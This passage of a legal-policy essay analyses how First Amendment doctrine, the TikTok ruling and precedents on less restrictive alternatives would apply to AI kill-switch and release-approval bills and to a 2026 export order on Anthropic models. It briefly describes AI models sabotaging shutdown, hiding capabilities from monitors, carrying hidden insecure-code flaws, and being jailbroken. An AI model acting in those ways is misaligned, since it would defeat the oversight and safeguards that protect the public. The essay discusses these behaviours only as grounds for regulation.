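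TikTok's 2022 offer was the most serious alternative to the law, and the judges treated every dispute about it as a matter of judgment to be left to the government. That was a very deferential version of strict scrutiny. The government lost the cable pornography case because it could not prove that a milder method would fail, whereas here it was enough that officials did not trust ByteDance.

A court would have less reason to accept the same distrust of an American AI company, since no foreign government can order OpenAI to break its promises. But after the Hugging Face breach, officials would have some basis for saying that a developer's own monitoring is not enough.

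Less restrictive alternatives matter less under intermediate scrutiny than under strict scrutiny. The Supreme Court asked only whether the Act was substantially broader than necessary, though it noted that the government had not ignored milder measures that had already worked elsewhere. Massachusetts had ignored such measures when it passed a law keeping people 35 feet from the entrances of abortion clinics, which the Court struck down in 2014.

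TikTok also argued that the Act was underinclusive, because other apps collect as much data and the Act's general rules exempted apps for product and travel reviews. The justices replied that the government may deal with its most pressing problem first. They distinguished *Brown*, where California had no persuasive reason to single out video games, because Congress had a good reason to single out TikTok. Defenders of a law that covers only the largest AI developers could give the same answer, provided those developers' models pose the greatest danger.

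### The conditions

The justices said that new technology and a rushed schedule called for caution, and that a law aimed at any other speaker would need "a distinct inquiry and separate considerations". They did not offer a general test. Still, lawyers will use the decision as a template, and five features of the case seem to have mattered most:

- Congress passed the law after the courts had blocked the President's ban.
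- A foreign government that Congress regarded as an adversary had power over the platform's owner.
- The law had a reason unrelated to what anyone said, strong enough that Congress would have acted on it alone.
- Officials had built a public record over several years and had tried to negotiate a milder solution.
- The remedy let the speech continue, since TikTok could show the same videos under a new owner.

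Not all of these are necessary. A neutral law can pass intermediate scrutiny when no foreign adversary is involved, as the cable television rules did. In the TikTok case, China's role gave the Court more reason to defer to Congress and explained why Congress could name a single company.

The last condition was also weaker in practice than it sounds. TikTok said that it could not be sold within 270 days, and the government did not contest this, so the justices accepted that the Act amounted to a ban but still treated it as conditional. The D.C. Circuit had said that China's restriction on exporting the algorithm was one of the main obstacles to a sale. A remedy can apparently meet this condition if the owner could cure the problem in principle, even if the service will probably shut down first.

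Critics think the Court gave too little weight to how a change of owner affects speech. A scholar writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that each app reflects the culture and politics of the people who run it, so a sale changes what users see and how they communicate. This argument is stronger for an AI model, because its developer's training choices shape every answer.

### A chatbot controlled from China

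If Congress barred American app stores from carrying a chatbot that a Chinese company runs on its own servers, the law would probably survive. People tell chatbots about their health, money and work, so the data are at least as sensitive as a list of videos someone has watched, and the same Chinese laws apply.

The 2024 Act already covers any app that ByteDance operates, which would include a chatbot. It probably does not cover chatbots from other Chinese companies, because its general rules apply only to apps on which users can see content made by other users, and most chatbots answer each person privately. To cover those chatbots, Congress would have to pass a new law and build a new record to support it.

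The government's case is much weaker if the Chinese company publishes its model's weights and an American runs them on a computer at home. No data would go to China, so the data-collection concern that justified the TikTok law would not apply. The government might argue that the model contains hidden flaws, such as a tendency to write insecure code for certain users. That argument is content-neutral, but the government would need evidence about the particular model.

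The government might instead argue that the model slants its answers in China's favor, for example about Taiwan. Officials in the TikTok case had named Taiwan as a likely subject of Chinese influence. Ginsburg accepted a similar argument because the manipulation would be secret and directed by a foreign state. The Supreme Court did not rely on that argument, and Gorsuch rejected it. The American users could also invoke their right to receive foreign propaganda.

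A forced sale would not help either, because a new owner could not recall copies already downloaded. A contributor to Just Security makes the related argument that export controls cannot determine who leads in AI when open-weight releases and networks of developers spread the technology across every continent. A court might conclude that a ban on downloads would heavily burden Americans while depriving China of very little.

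### Protecting weights from theft

A foreign state that stole the weights of an American model could run it without any of the developer's safeguards. Congress could require developers to prevent such theft with encryption, limits on staff access and network monitoring. Mark and Scher would require such protections in the licence for a frontier model, much as the federal nuclear regulator requires reactors to have features that prevent accidents.

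A duty to guard model weights against theft most closely resembles the law upheld in TikTok, although the foreign adversary would be the thief and not the owner. The reason for the duty has nothing to do with what a model says, and users could still ask the model anything. The government could reuse the TikTok record on Chinese hacking almost unchanged, and courts would have good grounds to defer to intelligence agencies about who is trying to steal what. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) examines whether model weights are protected expression, but a court could uphold a duty to guard them without settling that question. Similarly, a rule that newspapers must lock their printing plants at night would not need strict scrutiny merely because newspapers are speech.

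A law that stopped developers from publishing their weights would be a release restriction and would lose most of these advantages. California's SB 53 avoids this problem by requiring large developers to describe how they secure "unreleased" weights. That leaves a gap, because a company must protect its weights from thieves but may give them to everyone. Under *Brown*, a developer might use the gap to question whether the state really believes in the danger, but it should not matter much under the TikTok decision, because the government may deal with one part of a problem at a time. The distinction is also reasonable, because a company that publishes its weights has at least had a chance to test the model first.

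A state could pass this rule just as Congress could. Courts would defer less to a state's judgment about foreign spies, but a rule on computer security needs little deference to survive.

### Holding back an American model

A release restriction on an American developer fits the TikTok precedent worst. No foreign government controls the company, so a court would lack the strongest reason to defer. The developer will usually collect user data, but officials want to stop the release for unrelated reasons.

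Officials could still offer a neutral reason, such as the model's ability to break into networks. The remedy poses a greater difficulty. TikTok could in principle keep all its videos and its algorithm if it changed owners, and the D.C. Circuit relied on this when it denied that the Act was a prior restraint. A developer barred from releasing a model has no such option, and its users lose all of the model's output.

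Legislators could make the restriction conditional, letting the company release the model once it has fixed the problem. This would help show that the law is no broader than necessary, but it could also make the law content-based, depending on what the company has to fix. The Supreme Court found the TikTok law neutral partly because the company could not avoid it by altering its speech. A developer that can lift a restriction by training its model to refuse questions about pathogens is avoiding the law by altering what the model says. A condition concerning the security of the weights or the containment of agents would not have this flaw.

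The government would also need a record like the one on TikTok, which took about six years to build. Frontier models change too quickly for the government to spend two years negotiating over each one. Officials could build the record in advance by testing successive models and recording which safeguards worked. A restriction on a new model could then rest on several years of evidence about its predecessors, although the developer would argue that the new model is different.

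### What happened to TikTok

Biden had said he would not enforce the January 19 deadline, because he was leaving office the next day (Fitzhenry, 2025, *Supreme Court Rebuffs Free Speech Defense in Upholding TikTok Divestment*). TikTok went dark in the United States that weekend but returned before many users noticed it was gone (Wiggin and Dana, 2025, *Supreme Court Update*). Trump took office on January 20 and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He extended the pause repeatedly during 2025, although the Act allowed only one extension of up to 90 days, and only if he certified progress towards a sale.

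In January 2026 ByteDance transferred the American app to a joint venture whose leading investors were Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent. The Act treats a company as controlled by a foreign adversary if owners from that country hold at least 20 percent.

The government told the Supreme Court that the danger justified effectively banning TikTok on a fixed date, then let the same owner keep the app for another year. This does not undermine the ruling, because the justices were reviewing Congress's judgment on the record at the time, and a president's reluctance to enforce a law is not evidence that Congress was wrong. The lack of any known disaster in 2025 also proves little, because successful spying stays secret.

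The government's failure to enforce the TikTok deadline damages its credibility in the next case. A developer facing an urgent order could cite TikTok as an example of officials predicting serious harm and then tolerating the risk while they negotiated a sale. The damage would be greatest when the government asks a court to rule quickly. The justices had about two weeks to decide the TikTok case because of the deadline, and Gorsuch wrote that he could not be as certain as he would have liked. A judge who remembers that the deadline then went unenforced may insist on more time.

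The delay also strengthens a warning in the LPE Project's *The TikTok Ban and the Limits of the First Amendment* that if courts only lightly review laws aimed at the economic infrastructure of speech, presidents will be able to use those laws against their adversaries. Under the Act, the President decided whether a sale was good enough, and in 2025 he also decided week by week whether the app's distributors risked penalties. An AI law with the same structure would give a president that power over the companies whose models answer the public's questions. Congress could reduce the danger by writing the conditions for a sale or release into the statute and letting a court, rather than the President, decide whether a company has met them.

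## The AI Kill Switch Act and release approval: whether less restrictive means exist

The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law under intermediate scrutiny, so the government did not have to prove that a forced sale was the least restrictive way to protect Americans' data. Strict scrutiny would have required that proof. A law that lets officials block or shut down an AI model could face either test. In December 2026, members of Congress were promoting three proposals that would give officials this power.

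### Three federal proposals

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, applies to AI systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices. It covers companies that offer such a system to others through a hosted service or something similar and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to keep the technical ability to stop a system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down. The companies would also have to report any "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it.

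Once the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a covered incident has occurred, the Secretary may order the company to respond in proportion to it, up to a full shutdown. Four kinds of event count:

- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- a model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
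- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

None of these counts if it happens during structured testing. The company can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it must obey the order in the meantime. It has 60 days to seek review in the D.C. Circuit. The penalty is up to $2 million a day for breaking the Act and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order.

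*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes this as a power over AI systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower than that because officials must wait for an incident, but broader because the incident need not have hurt anyone. The bill also goes too far on user accounts. An emergency order could make a company suspend an account because the Secretary thinks its owner may break the company's terms of service, and such terms often forbid lawful speech.

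The other bill lets officials act before anything has gone wrong. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill takes most of its definition of catastrophic risk from California's SB 53, including the exclusion for public information. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a present or impending catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. So the Secretary would have to show that the risk exists now or soon will, but the disaster itself could be years away.

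The Secretary could issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made new ones. Anyone who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that no other federal official could use another route to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

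The third proposal is the National AI Charter Act, which Representative Pramila Jayapal released as a framework on October 1. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority. Charters would need renewal every ten years. Before releasing a high-risk system, a developer would have to demonstrate its safety in an isolated government testing facility and get federal approval. Federal inspectors could also order a shutdown directly.

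| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | National AI Charter Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could restrict a model | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | Federal approval body and inspectors |
| What would justify it | An incident that has happened | A present or impending risk | No proof yet that a high-risk system is safe |
| If the evidence is unclear | The model stays available | The model returns when the provisional order lapses | The model stays off the market |
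| Status in December 2026 | In a House committee | In two House committees | No bill text |

None of these is likely to reach a court soon in its present form. Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before the session ends on January 3, 2027, when every unpassed bill lapses. Trahan, who sponsors the FRONTIER Act with the Republican Jay Obernolte, has outlined a new version that would let stricter state laws stand. She has not released its text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January, but AP found no consensus on which ideas could pass, and President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry.

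### Proving that a milder measure would fail

The rule on alternatives comes from three Supreme Court cases, two that the government lost and one that a state won.

In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), Congress had required cable companies either to scramble sexual channels completely or to show them only at night. Most companies chose to show them at night, so adults in those areas could not watch them for two-thirds of the day, even if they had paid. The less restrictive alternative was to block the channels for households that asked, which fewer than one in 200 had done. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that once a challenger offers a plausible, less restrictive alternative, the government must prove that it would be ineffective. The alternative did not have to work every time. Because cable companies had barely advertised household blocking, its low use was not enough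 to prove it ineffective, and the government had to show that a well-publicized version would fail too.

An AI developer could use that last point to propose better filters if officials showed that people get past those on current models. But it was obvious how to advertise a blocking service, whereas nobody may know how to build a better filter. A court should ask the developer for some sign that a better filter is feasible before requiring the government to prove otherwise.

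*Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004) concerned the Child Online Protection Act, which set penalties of up to $50,000 and six months in prison for commercial websites that posted material harmful to minors without checking visitors' ages. Kennedy, again writing for five justices, thought filtering software on home computers was less restrictive, because adults without children could leave it off. He thought filters might also work better, because they could block foreign websites, which American prosecutors could hardly reach, and because a commission that Congress had created rated them above age checks. Congress could not force parents to install filters, but Kennedy wrote that it could encourage them to, for example with money. So a court may compare a restriction with subsidies and public programs as well as with milder prohibitions.

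He also explained that a judge should ask whether the law is the least restrictive of the available, effective options. The judge should not ask whether the law adds something to existing measures, because almost any restriction would pass that test. A government defending a ban on a model would therefore have to show more than that the ban makes people a little safer than filters do.

The state won in *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015). Lanell Williams-Yulee, a candidate for county judge, signed a mass mailing asking for campaign donations, and Florida reprimanded her under its rule against personal requests by judicial candidates. She argued that the state could instead allow mass letters, make judges withdraw from cases involving donors, or rely on its limits on donations. Chief Justice John Roberts rejected all three alternatives with little evidence of how they would work. He reasoned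 that frequent withdrawals could disrupt the courts and that donation limits did not address the harm to public confidence from the request itself. He also wrote that a state did not have to make fine distinctions between more and less troubling requests.

That reasoning would help a government trying to prevent a harm before it happens, since two of her alternatives would still have allowed the request. But only four of the five justices who upheld the rule applied strict scrutiny, which is probably why the majority in the 2025 Texas case did not count the rule among the laws that have survived that test. *Playboy* remains the safer guide to what a government would have to prove.

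### Alternatives under intermediate scrutiny

*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) concerned a Texas law that required proof of age, such as a government-issued ID, on commercial sites where more than a third of the material was sexual and harmful to minors. The websites relied on *Ashcroft* and again proposed filters. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the state only had to show that its interest would be achieved less effectively without the law, and that the law did not burden substantially more speech than necessary. He thought showing an ID was a modest burden on adults, who could still see everything on the site. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, thought Texas might well have passed strict scrutiny, but she would have required it to prove that no less restrictive method protected children as well.

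A state that relied on *Paxton* alone would underestimate intermediate scrutiny. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Court applied the same test to a Massachusetts law that kept people 35 feet from abortion clinic entrances, and struck it down. McCullen wanted to talk quietly to patients as they arrived. The Court accepted that the law was content-neutral and that the state had a real interest in safe access to clinics. But Massachusetts already had laws against blocking entrances, and it could not name one prosecution under them in 17 years. The crowding it described happened mainly at one Boston clinic on Saturday mornings. The Court held that the government must show that measures burdening substantially less speech would fail, not just that its chosen route is easier.

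The cases are consistent if the government must prove more when a law burdens speech more. The Texas law slowed adults down, while the Massachusetts law stopped McCullen from having the conversation at all. A rule requiring users of a biology model to show identification would look like the Texas law. A ban on releasing the model looks more like the Massachusetts law, and the government would have to explain why it had not first enforced a narrower rule.

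### Eight measures against one danger

Suppose Congress finds that some models give real help in making a dangerous virus. A developer that runs its model on its own servers challenges each response Congress might choose, arguing that a milder one would be enough. If the measure burdens speech, the government has to answer that argument with proof. The *Playboy* rule applies if the measure is content-based, and the looser rule of *Paxton* and *McCullen* applies if it is not. If the measure burdens no speech, the developer has to show that it is irrational.

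Liability after an attack is the mildest alternative and the easiest for the government to rule out. Making a biological weapon is already a federal crime, and Congress could also let victims sue the developer. The government could cite the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, as evidence that punishment does not stop everyone. The man the FBI blamed for them killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him. Damages might work better on a company, which has assets to lose, but no company could pay for the harm a pandemic causes, so the threat of damages gives it too little reason to prevent one.

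The FRONTIER Act requires any frontier developer to publish its risk assessments no later than the release of a new model. A published warning won't stop an attacker by itself, so the requirement's value depends on whether it changes what developers do. If a developer disclosed a serious weakness and then released the model without fixing it, that would be good evidence that publication doesn't change developers' behavior.

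An outside audit would check the developer's account. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire a licensed verifier to assess their safety measures at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would correct any problems, and the verifier would then judge whether its plan was adequate. The verifier could not force a correction, but would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. After a few years, the verifiers' reports would show how often developers ignored their advice. If developers nearly always followed it, the government would struggle to justify anything stricter.

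Identity checks would limit detailed biology answers to people whose names and workplaces the developer had verified. *Paxton* helps the government defend such checks, but the Texas law in that case kept children from material they had no right to see, whereas most adults who ask about viruses have lawful reasons. To show that identity checks are not enough, the government could present tests in which people got past them with stolen or borrowed accounts. It could also cite the 2001 anthrax attacks, because the FBI's suspect worked at the Army's biodefense laboratory and would have passed an identity check.

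The developer has a good argument that the government could instead require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and refuse orders for dangerous sequences, which would burden no speech. Since an attacker still needs materials after getting advice, a rule on DNA sales might prevent more attacks than a rule on chatbots. The government would have to prove that attackers could get around screening, for example by ordering from foreign sellers that don't screen or by making the DNA themselves. Congress would be in a weak position if it had never made screening mandatory, much as Massachusetts was when it had not used its existing laws.

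Output safeguards make the model refuse dangerous requests from everyone, or from everyone the developer has not verified. A filter that blocks a few dozen laboratory steps may burden less speech than an identity check that ends anonymous use of a chatbot, so a court may not rank the two as the government does. To justify going further than safeguards, the government would need tests in which skilled people tried to get past a current model's filters, and it would have to count only answers that helped them more than the internet did. The novice study by Zhang and colleagues is a start, but it used older models.

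Staged release would give a new model to vetted testers first and to the public later. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could require this, because such an order can be limited to particular people, purposes or means of access. The government would have to show that testing before release misses dangers that appear in wider use, and that a filter added afterwards would come too late. It would also have to say when the restricted stage ends, because otherwise the order would amount to a ban on public release.

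A ban on release is much harder to justify when the model runs on the developer's own servers. The government would have to prove that neither filters nor vetted access would work, and a developer that controls the servers can offer both at once. The government's best evidence would be failed attempts to separate the model's dangerous knowledge from the rest of its knowledge, or a record of the developer breaking its promises.

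The FRONTIER Act does not hold the Secretary to this standard. At the administrative hearing the Secretary needs only "adequate evidence", and a court may set aside a final order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The Secretary may also issue an order even if the developer could fix the problem. Congress cannot lower the standard of proof that the First Amendment sets, so a judge who found that an order burdened protected speech would require more proof than the bill does. Two other provisions would help the government. The order must describe any fix that would remove the danger, and the Secretary must lift the order to the extent that the danger has passed.

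The Act's limits on court review are a separate problem. Until the Secretary issues a final order, courts could review a provisional order only to decide whether the emergency powers themselves are constitutional. A developer could lose up to 45 days without any judge considering whether a milder order would have worked. If a release ban is a prior restraint, that delay is hard to reconcile with the Constitution's requirement of a prompt court ruling.

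A shutdown would take away a model that people already use, perhaps in hospitals or power companies. The Kill Switch Act would require Homeland Security to consider milder steps when it writes its rules, including slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities or moving users to an earlier version. Officials who seriously considered these steps would have a good answer to *McCullen*. They would also have better evidence than anyone trying to stop a release, because a model in use produces records. Those records could show, for example, that suspending accounts was not enough because attackers opened new ones as fast as the company closed them. A shutdown can also be short, and switching a model off for two days burdens less speech than never releasing it.

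The Kill Switch Act, however, would rarely suit this danger, because a chatbot that explains how to grow a virus is not resisting a shutdown or hiding from a monitor. Officials might argue that the answer was conduct the developer did not intend, but they could then act only after at least ten people had died or the damage had reached $100 million.

### Weights that anyone can download

Most of these alternatives assume that the developer controls the model, but a developer loses that control once it publishes the weights. It can no longer check users' identities, suspend their accounts, improve a filter they have removed or shut the model down. After publication, the government can still punish attackers, control laboratory materials and warn the public, but any measure that acts on the model itself has to come earlier.

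This makes a restriction on publishing weights easier to defend than a ban on a hosted model. The government would not have to prove that account suspensions would fail, because the developer could not offer them as an alternative. Testing before release would be a plausible alternative, but only if a bad result had consequences. The developer might also propose training the model without dangerous biology data, so that removing its filters would expose little dangerous knowledge. The government would then have to show that someone could restore that knowledge through further training at a realistic cost, which experiments can test.

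A restriction on releasing weights could also allow the developer to offer the same model through its own servers. Most users would still get the model's answers, so the burden would be smaller than under a complete ban. Some burden would remain, because a hosted version would not let people study how the model works, adapt it or use it without being monitored, as they can with downloaded weights.

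The government would still have to show that the restriction would achieve something, which it could not do if equally capable weights were already on the internet. A challenger would probably lose on whether filters would fail, so the main dispute would be whether this model offers an attacker more than the best one he can already download.

Both bills handle open weights badly. A company that only published weights would probably fall outside the Kill Switch Act, because it would not be offering a hosted service. The department could consider how weights are released when it updates its definitions, but no order could recall copies already downloaded. The FRONTIER Act treats publishing weights as a significant change that requires a new risk assessment, which is the right time to require one. Its emergency orders would also cover modified versions of a restricted model, but they would bind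 only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted in concert with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

### Whether a milder measure always exists

Judges have long worried that the search for less restrictive alternatives never ends. In a 1979 election case, Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that any judge with some imagination could think of a slightly less restrictive alternative to almost any law and use it to strike the law down. Justice Stephen Breyer similarly pointed out in his *Ashcroft* dissent that doing nothing is always less restrictive than doing something. A developer's lawyer could propose more monitoring, more reviewers, cheaper vaccines and better disease surveillance, and the government could not test them all.

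The usual reply is that an alternative has to work. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), which struck down an earlier internet indecency law, the Court referred to alternatives that would be at least as effective as the law. Better disease surveillance might be good policy, but it detects an epidemic after people have fallen ill, so a developer that proposed it would have to explain how it could substitute for preventing the epidemic. The same reasoning rules out liability after the fact, and Roberts's answers in *Williams-Yulee* support it.

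But strictly requiring an alternative to be equally effective causes the opposite problem, because a large enough predicted disaster makes every milder measure inadequate. Suppose one dangerous answer in 1,000 leads to an epidemic that kills 10 million people. Each dangerous answer that gets past a filter then causes 10,000 deaths on average. Even if the filter stops 99 percent of dangerous requests, the remaining one percent looks intolerable, and a ban looks necessary. The same reasoning would support a ban on any model whose filter sometimes fails, and then a ban on textbooks that sometimes help people do such harm.

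One way out is to separate how many failures the country should tolerate from how many there are. The tolerable number is a matter of policy, and a court could let Congress set a far lower limit for pathogens than anyone would set for scrambled cable channels. But the government should have to prove the actual number, which is a matter of fact, with tests of the filter and of what the unblocked answers add to other sources. The example depends entirely on the figure of one in 1,000, and nobody has measured anything like it.

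No court has adopted this division, and *Playboy* doesn't clearly support it. Kennedy could accept an alternative that sometimes failed because each failure, a child glimpsing a scrambled image, did limited harm. The precedents on alternatives all involve harms of that sort or a gradual loss of confidence in judges. If a case about pathogens reached the Supreme Court, the justices would have to decide for the first time how much risk of failure to accept in an alternative when a single failure could be irreversible.

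Whether Congress tries milder laws first could matter as much as how it words an approval requirement. In *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989), the Court struck down a federal ban on indecent telephone messages. Regulators had already approved milder rules, such as requiring access codes, and Congress had no evidence that those rules would fail. A challenger to Jayapal's approval requirement could make the same argument by pointing to the FRONTIER Act, or to an earlier Senate bill that would only have required developers to submit their models for government testing (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Members of both parties had proposed these bills, and Congress would have to explain why it rejected them.

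Enacting audits first would answer that challenge, because the audits would show whether developers correct dangerous models on their own. The risk of waiting for the reports seems reasonable for hosted models, since officials could step in later if the reports were bad. Waiting could be riskier for open weights, because a dangerous release during those years would be permanent. A short-term power to delay open-weight releases, alongside the audits, would be easier to justify than a general system of approval.

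## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The bills in Congress would let officials restrict a model after an incident or a finding of imminent danger. In June 2026, without any such law, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order led Anthropic to switch both models off for every customer. According to The Next Web (2026), the US government had never before used export controls to pull a commercial AI product, rather than hardware, off the market. No judge ruled on the order, so its constitutionality remains an open question.

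### The order and its withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

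Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He was worried that users could "jailbreak" the models, meaning get around their safeguards (Axios' *They screwed us* (2026)). On June 12 officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). Anthropic did not comply, and a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m.

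Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement applied "until further notice", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times quoting the letter. It covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not restrict Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone that evening.

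According to TechSpot's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*, Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with nationality checks while the order was still in force. The timeline in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) contradicts this, as does Lutnick's letter of June 26, which left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Public release | Release to a small group of partners |
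| June 12 | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| June 26 | Still off | Commerce allows access for listed organizations |
| June 30 | Commerce withdraws the controls | Commerce withdraws the controls |
| July 1 | Back for users worldwide | Back, with Anthropic still consulting the government on wider access |

Lutnick lifted the controls in return for Anthropic's promises to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to DW. The detailed terms are not public. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, but set no criteria for this and offered no hearing or appeal. Spencer Fane is a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order, but DW's account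 of the letter also includes the reservation.

### The government's reason and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick's letter said that foreign military intelligence services, in countries such as China and Russia, might use the models, but it gave no facts about this danger. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) summarizes a fuller account that the White House adviser David Sacks gave on social media that weekend. Sacks said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a jailbreak in Fable 5, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. DigitalToday reports that the National Security Agency reviewed Amazon's findings and that the administration judged the evidence sufficient. The government did not publish that review.

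Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the weakness was narrow and exposed only minor software flaws. It later tested other models on the same flaws, and several less capable ones found them too, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same.

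The company ran these tests on its own product, but it named the models, so rivals and officials could repeat them. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response wildly disproportionate, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*. But at least five other companies had also warned officials, so the government was not acting on one firm's complaint alone.

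The government's best argument rests on the dangerous abilities that the safeguards block. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. It also expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. An official who learned that users had got past Fable 5's filter in a small way could reasonably fear that a larger breach would follow. Anthropic answered that testers had spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one.

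### Legion's suit

Anthropic did not sue, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. The San Jose company, which makes software for lawyers, had built its products on Fable 5 and employed Canadian developers working in Canada. On June 23 it filed a complaint in the federal district court in Washington and asked for a preliminary injunction. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) lists claims that the order exceeded the export control statute, the statute on emergency economic powers and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions. It lists no First Amendment claim.

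Free speech came up indirectly. Legion argued that the models' answers were "informational materials". To protect the exchange of ideas, Congress has exempted such materials from the president's emergency powers over foreign trade. Lutnick had relied on the export control statute instead, but that statute generally bars Commerce from controlling anything the exemption protects, so the argument could have applied to his order too.

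Legion's main argument was that using a model over the internet is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why that argument is strong. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released". Someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees the model's weights or source code, and Commerce has said in the past that potential access alone is not a release. Commerce could reply that a foreign company can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train a copy on the answers. Anthropic has complained of this practice, called distillation. But Commerce does not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a release, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct its source code.

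Alan Rozenshtein, who thinks there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights, has suggested a way around this problem. Each answer might itself be controlled "technology" if it contains information needed to build something the export rules cover. The letter didn't rely on that theory, which would make the licence requirement apply to speech because of its content. Treating the model as a tool makes the order easier to defend under the First Amendment, but then the government has no release of technology to regulate.

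Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court decided any of these questions. Legion might have been able to continue, because Lutnick had expressly kept the power to restrict access again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the government cannot end a lawsuit by stopping the challenged conduct unless it shows that the conduct is not reasonably likely to recur.

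### Arguments from free speech

Congress has exempted export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on judicial review, so Legion's claim under that Act would probably have failed. The Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that courts can still hear constitutional claims unless Congress clearly says otherwise. The First Amendment may therefore matter more in the next case than it did in Legion's.

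The digital rights group EFF argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same problem as the 1990s export controls on encryption software, and that people need these tools to express themselves. The comparison helps a future plaintiff less than EFF implies, because Daniel Bernstein's encryption suit left no binding precedent and he wanted to publish his own code. Anthropic published nothing that users could run themselves. Users could make the stronger claim, that the order cut them off from information they had a right to receive.

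The government could first argue that the order covered people without First Amendment rights, citing the Supreme Court's 2020 holding that foreign organizations abroad have none. But foreigners living in the United States do have those rights, and the order covered many of them. The government could also argue, as Peter Salib does, that a chatbot's answers are nobody's speech, which would leave users with weaker protection as listeners.

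It would then say that Anthropic caused any harm to Americans by choosing to switch off the models for everyone. Legion's answer, quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, was that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had complied under threat. Legion's view seems right. Anthropic could not obey the letter in any other way that evening, and in the TikTok case the justices looked at a law's practical effect on users when they assumed that the First Amendment applied.

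### The order under intermediate scrutiny

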